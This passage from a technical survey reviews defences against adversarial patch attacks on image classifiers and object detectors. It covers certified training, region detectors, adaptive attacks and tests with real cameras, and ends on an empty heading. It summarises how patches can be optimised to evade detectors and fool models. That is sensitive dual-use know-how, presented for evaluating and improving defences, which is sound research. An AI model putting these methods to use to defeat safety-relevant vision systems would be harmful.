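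With 7×7 squares, a 5×5 patch can affect 5 + 7 − 1 = 11 positions in each direction, or 121 of the 1,024 positions on a CIFAR-10 image. In the worst case, the patch turns 121 votes for the right class into votes for its nearest rival. A simple certificate therefore requires the right class to lead by more than 2 × 121 = 242 votes. This rule is too strict if the right class didn't have all 121 votes to begin with. BagCert instead requires the lead outside the affected area to be more than 121 votes for every possible patch position.

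Metzen and Yatsura illustrate the difference with an example in which the patch affects three positions and the right class leads by 5. The simple rule requires a lead of more than 6, so it does not certify the image. But the right class leads by 4 outside the three positions, and the patch can create a deficit of at most 3 within them. The right class therefore still wins by at least 1, so BagCert can certify the image.

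Training aims directly at this kind of guarantee. The loss is

−min(lead / number of positions, M)

where the lead is over the strongest wrong class and M is a cap. A larger lead lowers the loss until it reaches the cap, after which the network gains nothing by increasing it further. Sharma and colleagues also argue that certification should ideally be part of the training objective, because adding it afterwards often requires extra tuning.

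On CIFAR-10 with a 5×5 patch, BagCert had 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy, and ran its certification check on all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds. A single trained network gave useful guarantees for squares up to 10×10. On ImageNet, BagCert's certified accuracy against a 32×32 patch was 22.9%, compared with 18.9% under the simple rule.

De-randomised smoothing, the strip-voting method described earlier, limits the patch's influence in a similar way. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports about 83.8% clean and 57.6% certified accuracy for the 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10. The base classifier trains on strips, but its loss contains no worst-case bound, so the method is not certified training in the strict sense.

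*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) keeps the voting rule and replaces the convolutional network with a transformer. In the running example, the patch can touch 50 of the 224 strips when each is 19 pixels wide, so a certificate requires a lead of more than 100 votes. The table gives the paper's ImageNet results.

| Smoothed classifier | Strip width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
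| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 19 pixels | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-S, a similar-sized transformer | 19 pixels | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| ViT-B, a larger transformer | 19 pixels | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViT-B | 37 pixels | 73.2% | 38.2% |

A transformer can skip the blank parts of the image, which also makes it faster. The wider strips improved clean accuracy and barely reduced certified accuracy, although the patch touches more of them. Still, 38% is well below the 62.1% that *PatchCleanser* certified for the same patch size, also without an alarm. This is probably because *PatchCleanser*'s masks leave most of the image visible.

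Column smoothing is also weak against wide patches. Tests with square patches don't show this, and an attacker has no particular reason to prefer squares. Metzen and Yatsura tried patches with an area of 24 pixels in different proportions on CIFAR-10. Patches 12 or 24 pixels wide crossed so many column strips that certified accuracy for column smoothing fell almost to zero, while BagCert's was at least 40% for every shape.

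### Newer work on proofs

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bounds as the core of all recent leading methods for certified training. *Position* (2025) notes that such methods need a modified training loss and, until recently, worked with only a few kinds of network.

Some recent research seeks better proofs for networks that are already trained. In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) divide the image into groups of pixels and suppose that the attacker may change k groups, each by a total of at most ε, so they don't have to check patch positions one by one. Their program solves a slightly easier problem, in which the attacker may spread a total change of kε over any groups. This includes everything the original attacker could do, so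 a proof for the easier problem also holds for the original.

On one small network trained on attacked digits, the method verified 91% of 100 images, compared with at most 70% for older methods. The older methods seem to have allowed changes across the whole image, so they faced a broader attack. On a larger network with ordinary training, the new method verified 69%, while two of the older ones verified 84%.

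These results cover much smaller changes than a patch can make under the usual threat model. Each group contained four pixels on a fixed grid, and ε was between 0.02 and 0.3, whereas turning four pixels from black to white is a change of 2 by the same measure. Each check considered only one wrong class. The networks had at most three hidden layers, and Nakagawa and colleagues leave larger images and modern designs to future work.

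*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) calls patch certification intractable for existing methods and presents PREMAP2, which can handle irregular shapes. PREMAP2 divides the possible patch contents into smaller sets and proves as many of these sets harmless as it can. In one example, the patch is a triangle of light that falls on a stop sign and can only brighten pixels, and the target was to cover 90% of the possible contents. That coverage is useful for sunlight, whose pattern isn't chosen to cause errors, but an attacker would look for a patch in the remaining 10%.

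### Training on attacks instead of bounds

Adversarial training also makes a classifier more robust, but gives no proof of that robustness. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained classifiers on images with adversarial rectangles. For each training image, their program moves a grey rectangle to find the position where it does the most harm. It then optimises the pixels inside the rectangle at that position, and trains the classifier to give the right label anyway.

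In a test on 40 stop signs with adversarial stickers, the method's accuracy was over 90% with a full search for the worst position, and about 85% with a faster search that tried only a few promising positions. Adversarial training on faint changes to the whole image left accuracy below 50% under the stronger attacks. In another test, the rectangle-trained face classifier remained highly accurate when a patch covered 20% of the image.

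These are good results, but the training only uses the patches that the search finds. A grey rectangle may do little harm at the position where an optimised patch would do the most. For a given image and network,

loss from the patch found ≤ loss from the worst patch ≤ loss from the interval bounds.

Certified training reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss over all patches, whereas adversarial training reduces only the loss on the patches its attack finds. However, interval bounds can include combinations of values that no real patch could produce, and training the network to withstand these probably explains part of the large drop in clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues leave open whether anyone could certify a classifier against their adversarial rectangles without losing practical performance.

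### Certified training and detection compared

The next table compares certified training with region detectors and with the covering methods that raise an alarm. The last row is for a 32×32 image, and its entry for covering methods uses the Minority Reports defence of McCoyd and colleagues with a 5×5 patch.

| | Certified training | Region detector | Covering with an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
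| When most of the work happens | During training | Varies | On every image |
| Guarantee | The label is right | Usually none | The label is right or an alarm goes off |
| May refuse an image | No | Depends on the response | Yes |
| What the designer must know about the patch | Its maximum size and shape | Often its typical appearance | Its maximum size and shape |
| Classifier runs per image | 1 | Usually few | 676 |

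The single run in the first column produces a label. Metzen and Yatsura criticise interval bounds for needing a separate run for each patch position, but those runs are needed only to calculate a certificate. The operator of a certified network can use its labels without calculating a certificate for each image.

Certified training and covering both depend on the patch size, but at different stages. A defender who expects larger patches can enlarge the masks in a covering method and may not need to retrain the classifier. A network trained on interval bounds for small patches may need retraining, although the designer can still recalculate its certificates for the new size.

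Whether the system may refuse an image matters most when comparing scores. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 and a 5×5 patch.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | May refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval bounds | 47.8% | 30.3% | No |
| Smoothing | 83.8% | 57.6% | No |
| BagCert | 86% | 60% | No |
| Minority Reports, high threshold | 92.4% | 43.8% | Yes |
| Minority Reports, medium threshold | 90.6% | 62.1% | Yes |
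| Minority Reports, low threshold | 78.8% | 77.6% | Yes |

These certificates are not equivalent, because McCoyd and colleagues count a defence as successful if it refuses to classify an attacked image, while Chiang and colleagues require the correct label. An attacker can therefore still stop Minority Reports from classifying a certified image by setting off the alarm, but can't make Chiang and colleagues' network mislabel an image it certifies.

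The ability to refuse images probably explains only part of the gap between Minority Reports and interval bounds. BagCert never refuses an image, yet on both measures it comes within about five points of Minority Reports at the medium threshold. Most of the improvement over interval bounds therefore seems to come from limiting what the patch can affect. Refusal makes a bigger difference at the low threshold, where Minority Reports certifies 77.6% of images but loses about 14 points of clean accuracy, largely to false alarms.

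A defence can also belong to both kinds, as Minority Reports does to some extent through its occlusion training. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* goes further and trains on the exact masks that *PatchCleanser* uses. With an ordinary ResNet-50, *PatchCleanser* certified only 4.8% of traffic signs, because a mask in the centre often hides the digits or symbol that identifies the sign. A smaller network had an error rate of about 3% with masks at the border, but 50% to 59% with the four masks over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit signs got a certificate.

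Mask-aware training covers every training image with a random pair of the defence's 36 masks. Half the time, it draws the first mask from the 16 in the middle of the grid, where the network needs the most training. This raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy to 60.0%, while the defended system's clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The loss is still the error on individual masked images rather than a worst-case bound. But the training directly targets the condition for a certificate, which is that the network gives the right label for all 666 combinations of one or two masks.

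### Is detection the easier problem?

Detection seems easier, because a detector can raise an alarm without working out what the patch is hiding. Wu and colleagues call detection "inherently weaker than robustness", because even with a perfect detector we must still decide what to do with the image. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this advantage is limited for attacks whose size is measured as a distance between images.

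Suppose a detector labels a clean image x correctly without raising an alarm. Suppose also that for every image within distance ε of x, it either gives the right label or raises an alarm. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that is right for every image within ε/2 of x:

1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If there is no alarm, output its label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.

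The search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image z, then z is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so z is within ε of x. Since the detector accepts z, its label for z must be right.

The same idea appears in error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because two changes never turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

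Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust to distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust to distance ε. Neither construction is practical, because searching every nearby image would take far too long, but neither needs more training data than the original model. Tramèr therefore proposes using the result to test whether claims about detection are plausible. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied a much more robust classifier than anyone had built at the time. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%.

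The theorem doesn't cover patches as it stands. Tramèr points out that the size of a patch isn't a proper distance, because it breaks the triangle inequality. If someone adds a patch in one corner of an image and then another in the opposite corner, each step changes only a small square, but no small square contains both changes. Counting patches instead of measuring their size avoids this problem. The following version adapts Tramèr's argument and doesn't appear in the paper.

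Let A₁(x) be all the images that an attacker can make from x with one patch of a fixed size, and A₂(x) all those that they can make with two, which may overlap. Suppose a detector labels x correctly without an alarm and, for every image in A₂(x), either gives the right label or raises an alarm. Build a classifier that outputs the detector's label if there is no alarm. If there is an alarm, it searches every image in A₁(x̂), which means trying every possible content at every possible position, and outputs the label of one that the detector accepts. This classifier gives the right label for every x̂ in A₁(x):

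- If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because an image with one patch also belongs to A₂(x).
- If it raises an alarm, the search can find x by putting the original pixels back under the patch, so at least one accepted image exists.
- Any image that the search finds differs from x̂ in one square, and x̂ differs from x in one square. The found image therefore belongs to A₂(x), and the detector's label for it is right.

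A detector that is robust to two patches can thus be turned, with unlimited search, into a classifier that is robust to one. The detector must accept the clean image, because a system that raises an alarm on every image would pass the rest of the test, but the search would find nothing. For the same reason, HiCert's certificates for images that set off its alarm even when clean don't count here.

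The argument doesn't show that detecting one patch is as hard as classifying correctly despite one patch. Most designers are choosing between these two tasks, and detection may well be easier. The argument also can't be used to judge the plausibility of detectors that claim to work only against single patches, as many of the region detectors described earlier do.

To certify that an alarm will catch two patches, the agreement rule for covering methods requires the right label under every pair of masks, since some pair hides both patches. *PatchCleanser* requires the same thing to certify the right label despite one patch. A single set of checks therefore proves both guarantees, as long as the classifier also labels the unmasked image correctly. These checks are feasible because covering a square removes whatever the attacker put there, so the defender only has to search through positions,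 not contents.

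## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The covering methods have proofs that hold for every patch up to a stated size. Most region detectors have no such proof, so the evidence for them consists of failed attacks, and its value depends on what the attackers knew about the defence.

The evaluator has to attack the region detector, the step that covers or fills in the region, and the protected model together. A high detection rate on patches made to fool only the classifier proves little, because a real attacker can search for a patch that also escapes detection. Testing only the region detector is also inadequate, because a patch that escapes it may no longer fool the classifier.

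### Two defences that failed in 2020

Chiang and colleagues ran this kind of test on local gradients smoothing and digital watermarking, using ImageNet classifiers. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Defence | What the attacker knew | 42×42 patch | 52×52 | 60×60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothing | Classifier | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Smoothing | Classifier and defence | 14% | 5% | 3% |
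| Watermarking | Classifier | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Watermarking | Classifier and defence | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The new tests used the same classifiers as the original papers and mostly reproduced their published results when the attacker ignored the defence. The original papers' measurements were therefore sound, but their attacks were too weak. The new attacker wasn't especially powerful, since it could place patches only in the corners of the image.

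Naseer and colleagues had considered an attacker who knew about the smoothing, and reported that their defence still worked. Their attack used a rough approximation of the defence, while Chiang and colleagues used the smoothing step itself. Researchers can therefore test a defence against an "adaptive attack" and still greatly overestimate how well it works.

### A benchmark of eleven defences

Developers usually test their own defences, each with different patches and settings. Zheng and colleagues ran the same tests on 11 defences, using 13 attacks and 11 object detectors. They made 94 patches with full access to the object detectors and produced a dataset of 94,000 images. In the hiding attacks, every labelled person in an image had a patch. The attacker knew the object detector but not the defence, so the scores below don't show how well the defences work against an attacker who knows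 them.

The table gives AP for people. The lowest score is for the worst combination of attack and object detector. Adyolo is a YOLO object detector with an extra class for patches.

| Defence | Average under attack | Lowest under attack | Clean images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.7 | – | 92.7 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 |
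| Local gradients smoothing | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 |
| Adyolo | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 |
| *Segment and Complete* | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 |
| Z-Mask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 |

The top three are nearly tied on average. NutNet has the best worst-case result but loses more on clean images than the other two. The smoothing row tests a modified version of that method. Zheng and colleagues kept its way of finding patches but filled in the regions as the other defences do, because the original step of darkening pixels no longer removes most modern patches.

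The undefended score of 30.7 probably makes all the defences look better than they are. Zheng and colleagues also give scores for five of the individual attacks. Averaged over those five, NutNet scores 76.5, PAD 76.5, NAPGuard 75.4 and *Segment and Complete* 61.0, all within about half a point of their scores in the table. But the undefended average for the same five attacks is 51.9, not 30.7. The lower figure may be an average over the strongest attack on each object detector. If so, NutNet's improvement, compared like for like, is about 25 points instead of 46.

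The other two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified methods, so Zheng and colleagues compared them with the rest in a smaller test that limited the number of patches. With one patch on YOLOv3, AP was 32.2 with no defence, 87.4 with NutNet, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 68.5 with DetectorGuard. This comparison favours the uncertified methods, because a better attack could greatly lower NutNet's score, whereas no patch in the stated class can lower the certified part of the other two scores.

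### Why good localisation is not enough

NAPGuard located patches best overall in this benchmark, but it was not the best defence. Against DM-NAP, an attack that disguises the patch as a picture of a Pomeranian, NAPGuard's masks had an IoU of 35.0 out of 100, compared with 18.6 for PAD and 13.0 for NutNet. However, its AP for people was the lowest of the three, at 74.0, compared with 84.6 for PAD and 81.3 for NutNet. PAD tends to mark a lot of background along with the patch, which lowers its IoU but often leaves enough of the person to detect.

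Zheng and colleagues also found that defences located larger patches more accurately but protected the object detector less well against them. An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests why. They enlarged a patch on each person and compared NutNet's results with those for plain grey squares of the same size, which have no adversarial content. They measured patch height as a share of the diagonal of the person's bounding box.

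| Patch height | No defence | NutNet | Plain grey square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 32.7 | 76.2 | 79.8 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 34.4 | 33.4 |

YOLOv2's AP on clean images was 84.7. At the largest patch size, NutNet did as well as one could expect of any defence that covers the patch in grey, but the object detector still missed most people because the grey area hid so much of them. A control with plain grey patches is easy to run, and it separates failures of the region detector from the effects of occlusion.

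### Patches that look natural

Several defences gave almost no protection against natural-looking patches, such as those from GNAP and DM-NAP, which use image generators to make pictures of dogs. T-SEA and AdvPatch start from noise instead. The scores are average precision (AP) for detecting people.

| Attack | No defence | *Segment and Complete* | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
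| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 68.4 |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 84.6 |

*Segment and Complete* raised AP by at most 0.2 points against the dog patches, and DIFFender lowered it by 6.0 points against GNAP. Even NAPGuard, which was built for natural-looking patches, gained only 2.8 points against DM-NAP. However, the dog patches were also much weaker attacks than T-SEA. Object detectors with no defence did about as well against them as detectors with a good defence did against T-SEA. At least in these tests, making a patch look natural removed most of its effect.

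Wu and colleagues had argued that natural-looking patches are hard to detect because their fine detail resembles that of their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and noise-based patches. They then compared the patches using features extracted by a standard vision network. The noise-based patches were mostly close to one another, while the natural-looking ones were further away. On this account, a trained region detector misses patches that look like dogs because they are unlike its training examples, not because dogs are inherently hard to find. One noise-based attack was also an outlier on YOLOv2, and it got past NAPGuard and Adyolo as well, which fits this explanation.

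Classifiers may be in a worse position. *IAP* (2025) describes barely visible patches and tests them against six defences, including Jedi, Jujutsu, DIFFender and DiffPAD. The patches had a high success rate against all six, reaching 100% against *Segment and Complete*, where no other attack exceeded 11.6%. The attacker didn't need to know about the defences, because the patches were not tuned to any of them. In these tests, less conspicuous patches were no weaker than more conspicuous ones.

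### What retraining adds

If unfamiliar patches are the problem, more varied training should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained *Segment and Complete*, Adyolo and NAPGuard on part of their dataset, and AP rose by an average of 15.09 points across 21 combinations of defence and attack. The median gain was 8.0 points. A large part of the average comes from *Segment and Complete* against AdvCloak, a rectangular patch, where AP rose from 4.2 to 71.3.

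Retraining also helped against unfamiliar patches. AdvCloak and AdvTshirt were absent from the training data, and the six combinations that involve them gained 28.7 points on average. But Adyolo still scored only 22.4 against AdvCloak after retraining. The choice of data also matters, since retraining NAPGuard on the much smaller APRICOT dataset lowered its score on both unfamiliar attacks by more than 8 points.

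None of these patches was designed to defeat the retrained defences. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) examines how well an attacker can respond to retraining, though it retrains the object detector itself instead of a region detector. The experiments alternate between optimising patches against YOLOv10 and retraining it on them. Later versions were more robust than earlier ones, but new patches optimised against them still reduced performance more than plain grey patches did.

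### The disagreement over NutNet

Jing and colleagues published much worse results for NutNet in 2026. They tested three object detectors with 11 patches each, and the detectors scored lower with NutNet than with no defence in 22 of the 33 combinations. The table averages their scores over the 11 patches.

| Object detector | No defence | NutNet | PAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 69.5 | 69.2 | 87.0 |
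| YOLOv8 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 84.1 |
| DETR | 80.7 | 76.5 | 87.9 |

The worst case was a flower patch on DETR, where NutNet cut the score from 90.8 to 77.8.

Part of the explanation is that many of these patches did little harm. Zheng and colleagues made patches separately for each object detector, while Jing and colleagues seem to have used one set of patches on all three. With the flower on DETR, even a perfect defence could have added only about 4 points, since the score on clean images was 94.8. NutNet marked harmless areas in almost every image, and these mistakes lower the score just as much when there is no damage to repair. There is a hint of this in the earlier benchmark too, where YOLOv7 withstood the patches best, with an AP of 65.1, and NutNet lowered it to 63.7.

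Weak patches can't be the full explanation, though. Three of the numbered patches cut YOLOv8's score to between 50 and 52, which left plenty of room for recovery, but NutNet changed the score by less than 1.5 points in each case. It seems to have missed those patches, as it missed most examples of P1.

The two groups also seem to have run the defence differently. On DETR, Lin and colleagues, who developed NutNet, tested a patch made with the AdvPatch method and saw AP rise from 76.9 to 82.4 with the defence. Jing and colleagues tested what appears to be the same type of patch and saw AP fall from 76.3 to 73.7. The results on clean images also conflict, with AP rising from 85.7 to 92.4 in one paper and falling from 94.8 to 90.8 in the other. Different thresholds could explain the gap, and so could a different way of resizing the images, because NutNet's blocks are designed around a particular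 input size. Settling the question would require rerunning the defence on both sets of patches with the same settings.

The paper reporting the unfavourable results introduces SATED as a rival defence, and two of its authors also developed PAD. Lin and colleagues had an interest in NutNet doing well. Zheng and colleagues tested other people's defences, so their ranking probably deserves the most trust, despite the doubtful baseline. The safest reading is that NutNet helps against strong patches of the kinds in their benchmark, and may do more harm than good against weak or unfamiliar ones.

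### Which methods held under adaptive attack

Zheng and colleagues also attacked each defence using knowledge of how it works. The attacker's options varied between defences, so the results aren't directly comparable.

| Defence | What the attacker had | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Segment and Complete* | The developers' own adaptive attack | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | The developers' own adaptive attack | More affected than DIFFender |
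| DIFFender | The developers' own adaptive attack | Less affected than NutNet |
| Jedi, Z-Mask | The developers' own adaptive attacks | Patches that avoided detection lost their effect |
| Adyolo, NAPGuard | Gradients through the whole defence | Affected |
| Local gradients smoothing | Knowledge of what it looks for | Bypassed fairly easily |
| PAD | Knowledge of what it looks for, but no gradients | Largely unaffected |

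They conclude that two kinds of defence are relatively robust: those that use complex or random models (PAD and DIFFender) and those that look for a property all patches share (Jedi and Z-Mask).

The argument for the second kind is that the attacker's two aims conflict. If a patch needs high entropy to work, removing the entropy also removes the threat. Lin and colleagues make a similar argument for NutNet, with measurements. Their attacker knew everything about NutNet and tried to fool the object detector and evade NutNet at the same time. The table gives AP for YOLOv3.

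| Attacker's priority | NutNet off | NutNet on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object detector only | 20.6 | 83.7 |
| Mostly the object detector | 42.9 | 76.9 |
| Mostly escaping NutNet | 63.0 | 80.5 |

The patches that were better at escaping NutNet did much less harm, and the best compromise only brought AP down to 76.9. Lin and colleagues also tracked one attack as it ran and found that changes that helped the patch fool the object detector consistently made it easier for NutNet to detect. This is better evidence than a report that an attack failed, because it includes a reason. But the attacker had to use a substitute for NutNet's final masking step, which gives no usable gradient, and the paper reports only two compromises between fooling the detector and escaping NutNet. Some patch might still achieve both, even if the two aims conflict on average.

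They ran a similar attack on *Segment and Complete*, which left YOLOv3 with an AP of 43.7. The defence had already scored only 45.6 to 48.0 against patches not designed to evade it. In its developers' own adaptive test, described earlier, it kept Faster R-CNN at 44.0 mAP out of 49.0. The style of patch seems to have mattered more here than the attacker's knowledge of the defence.

### Robust, or only hard to optimise against?

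PAD's result is the hardest to interpret. The attacker couldn't obtain gradients through its segmentation model, so Zheng and colleagues tried to make the patch resemble its surroundings instead. This indirect attack failed, which may mean that PAD is robust or that nobody has yet attacked it properly. The same doubt applies to DIFFender. Zheng and colleagues attribute its resistance to the difficulty of training an attack against a random process, so a harmful patch may still exist.

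This objection goes back to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and has often proved right. The evidence comes mostly from classifiers under faint changes to the whole image, so it applies to patches only by analogy. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) re-examined five random defences that earlier researchers had broken with attacks designed to handle randomness. Ordinary attacks without that design also succeeded on 96% to 100% of images if they ran for long enough. A more elaborate defence, which drew on 25 random transformations, went unbroken for three years.

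Gao and colleagues also found an inherent trade-off in random defences. A random defence lowers accuracy unless the classifier learns to tolerate the randomness, but the better it learns this, the less the randomness protects it. In a simplified setting, they proved that robustness strictly decreases as this tolerance increases.

DiffPure, a defence for classifiers, is a closer comparison because it uses a diffusion model, as DIFFender does. It adds noise to the whole image and uses the model to remove it. Its developers reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *ADBM* (2024) reports that a later evaluation method lowered this to 51.13%, and that its own stronger attack lowered it to 45.83%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a similar estimate of 46.84%. Stronger testing therefore reduced the measured robustness of the same defence by about a third,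 although it kept a good deal of robustness to these attacks.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) helps explain why the early tests overestimated the defences' robustness. A common shortcut treats the defence as if it left the image unchanged. This is roughly true of blurring or JPEG compression, but diffusion models alter even clean images considerably, so the shortcut misdirects the attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes another defence whose developers used the shortcut appropriately but didn't properly account for the defence's randomness. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) warn that attacks which leave out part of a defence's calculations can produce "severely inflated robustness estimates".

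Evaluators can also overstate an attack's success. In *Keep It Real* (2025), the first attack on a diffusion defence did no more damage than random noise. A second attack, which took two high-end processors two days, started with 64 correctly classified images and reduced accuracy to 14.1% after 100 steps. However, an image seems to have counted as broken if the classifier got it wrong at any step. A randomised defence causes some errors by chance, and an independent error rate of just 2% per step would leave only 13% of images unbroken after 100 steps, even if the attack did nothing. The second attack may well have worked, but the 14.1% figure could greatly exaggerate its effect.

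Complexity and randomness are weak reasons to trust a defence. They make an attack take more effort, which may deter a casual attacker. But an attacker only has to make that effort once for a patch that works in many scenes, and can then print as many copies as they like. There is better reason to trust a defence when tests show that making a patch harder to detect also makes it worse at fooling the model, though this doesn't guarantee robustness as a certificate would.

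### Do robust anomaly detectors exist?

Region detectors resemble the anomaly detectors that factories and hospitals use to find scratches or tumours, so progress on those might carry over. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) tested ten such anomaly detectors on eight sets of industrial and medical images. Their attacker knew the detector and could change every pixel by up to 8/255 to make abnormal images look normal and vice versa. The scores are AUROC, the chance in percent that a random abnormal image gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50.

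The detector that scored best on clean images fell from 98.1 to 7.4 under attack, so the attacker had almost completely reversed its ranking. None of the ten detectors averaged above 21 under attack. Six were also retrained on attacked images, but none of those scored above 27 on any of the four datasets reported.

The same paper introduces a more robust detector called PatchGuard, which is unrelated to PatchGuard++. It creates artificial anomalies by distorting a rectangle in the main part of a normal image, then trains a vision transformer to mark the rectangle while an attacker interferes. Training also encourages the transformer to spread its attention over more of the image. Under attack, PatchGuard scored 74.1 for detecting abnormal images and 81.1 for locating the abnormal pixels. The trade-off was a lower detection score on clean images, at 89.3. Results were similar under several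 other attacks.

So some anomaly detectors are fairly robust, at least against faint changes and on images of a familiar kind of object. This robustness may not extend to adversarial patches. A patch attacker can't change pixels outside the patch, which makes detection easier, but can change those inside it by any amount, which PatchGuard's training didn't cover. Street scenes also vary far more than photographs of one factory product.

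### Judging a published result

These questions catch most of the problems described above.

- Did the attacker know only the protected model, or the region detector and its settings as well?
- Did the attack go through the real defence, or through a substitute for the parts that give no gradient? If it used a substitute, how closely does that match the real thing?
- Do the adaptive patches still fool the model when the defence is off? A patch that escapes detection because it has become harmless isn't a failure of the defence, and catching one isn't much of a success.
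- Did accuracy level off as the attack ran for longer, or was it still falling when the evaluators stopped?
- If the defence is random, how many runs did each image get, and how many errors happen by chance without an attack?
- Was the attack adapted to every defence in the comparison? The adaptive patches in *SpaNN*, for example, were optimised only against SpaNN, so its rivals' scores in that test are not adaptive results.
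- Does the score without a defence come from the same patches and the same kind of average as the score with one?
- Were there natural-looking patches, several sizes and more than one patch per image, and had the defence trained on any of them?
- How does the result compare with a plain grey patch of the same size?
- What did the defence do to clean images at exactly the same settings?
- What was the worst result, as well as the average?
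- Has anyone without a competing defence repeated the test? Jing and colleagues, for instance, report that an adaptive attack on SATED had "almost no attack effect", but give the attack a single sentence.

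## Results with real cameras, and the cost of running the defence

In most of the tests described so far, a program pasted the patches into the images. With a printed patch, the printer, the scene's lighting and the camera lens all change the pixels that reach the model. A defence in real use must also keep up with the camera, which at 30 frames a second produces a new frame about every 33 milliseconds (ms).

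### Printed patches in front of a phone camera

Zheng and colleagues included a camera test in their benchmark of defences for object detectors. They took 540 frames of 30 printed patches with an iPhone 16 Pro, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light and at angles from −90° to 90°.

The attacks weakened with distance. AP for people rose from about 60 at the nearest position to 85 at 9 metres. A patch at 9 metres appears a third as wide as it does at 3 metres, so the camera records much less of its fine pattern. Brighter light also weakened the attacks and improved the defences' results.

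The defences did worst within 30° of a head-on view, where AP was 30–50% lower than at other angles. This may be due more to the attacks than to the defences, because a flat patch turned 60° away from the camera looks half as wide, which distorts the pattern that the attacker optimised. The head-on view also matters most for a camera above a door, because people walk straight towards it.

These trends are only approximate. Each patch had 18 frames on average, but three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations before counting the different angles. The test can't have covered every combination for every patch, so part of the apparent effect of distance, for example, could come from light or angle.

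PAD had one of the best average scores in the digital tests, but many other defences beat it in the tests with real cameras. It still found and removed the patches, but it tended to misidentify people as patches and remove them too. This may be because PAD looks for content that seems unrelated to its surroundings, and a person standing in front of a building can fit that description. Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences that do well digitally generally do well with real cameras too, but PAD, one of their top three, is an exception, so a digital ranking is only a rough guide. They leave patches printed on clothes and cars to future work.

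### APRICOT and its low starting rate

The APRICOT photographs show 60 different printed patches designed to make an object detector report something that isn't there. SATED cut attack success on these photographs from 7.97% to 2.25%. The table compares this result with those of the other defences that Jing and colleagues ran on Faster R-CNN, and converts each rate into a number of photographs out of the 138 tested in *Segment and Complete*.

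| Defence | Attack success | Photographs out of 138 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.97% | 11 |
| *Segment and Complete*, original | 6.31% | 8.7 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 5.07% | 7 |
| Jedi | 4.21% | 5.8 |
| NutNet | 2.29% | 3.2 |
| SATED | 2.25% | 3.1 |
| *Segment and Complete*, trained on APRICOT | 2.17% | 3 |

The attack rarely succeeds even without a defence, so this test has little power to tell good defences apart. If the undefended rate comes from those 138 photographs, the attack failed on 127 of them with no defence in place, and only the other 11 can show whether a defence works. Each photograph accounts for 0.72 percentage points, and the last three rows differ by much less than that. The results suggest that these defences help, but don't show which is best.

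Of the seven defended and undefended rates in the last column, three match whole numbers of photographs. The other four don't, even as averages over three runs, so Jing and colleagues probably measured them on a different set of photographs. In that case, 7.97% may not be the right baseline for SATED's 2.25%.

The APRICOT tests by Ma and colleagues started from a much higher attack success rate of 42.4%, probably because they defined success more broadly. The higher starting rate leaves more room for defences to differ, but even the best defence only reduced it to 24.8%.

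SATED marked few harmless areas on APRICOT. In 89.1% of the photographs, at most 1% of the pixels it marked lay outside the patch. This is encouraging, but a photograph in which SATED marked nothing might also count as a success by this measure.

### Systems on the market

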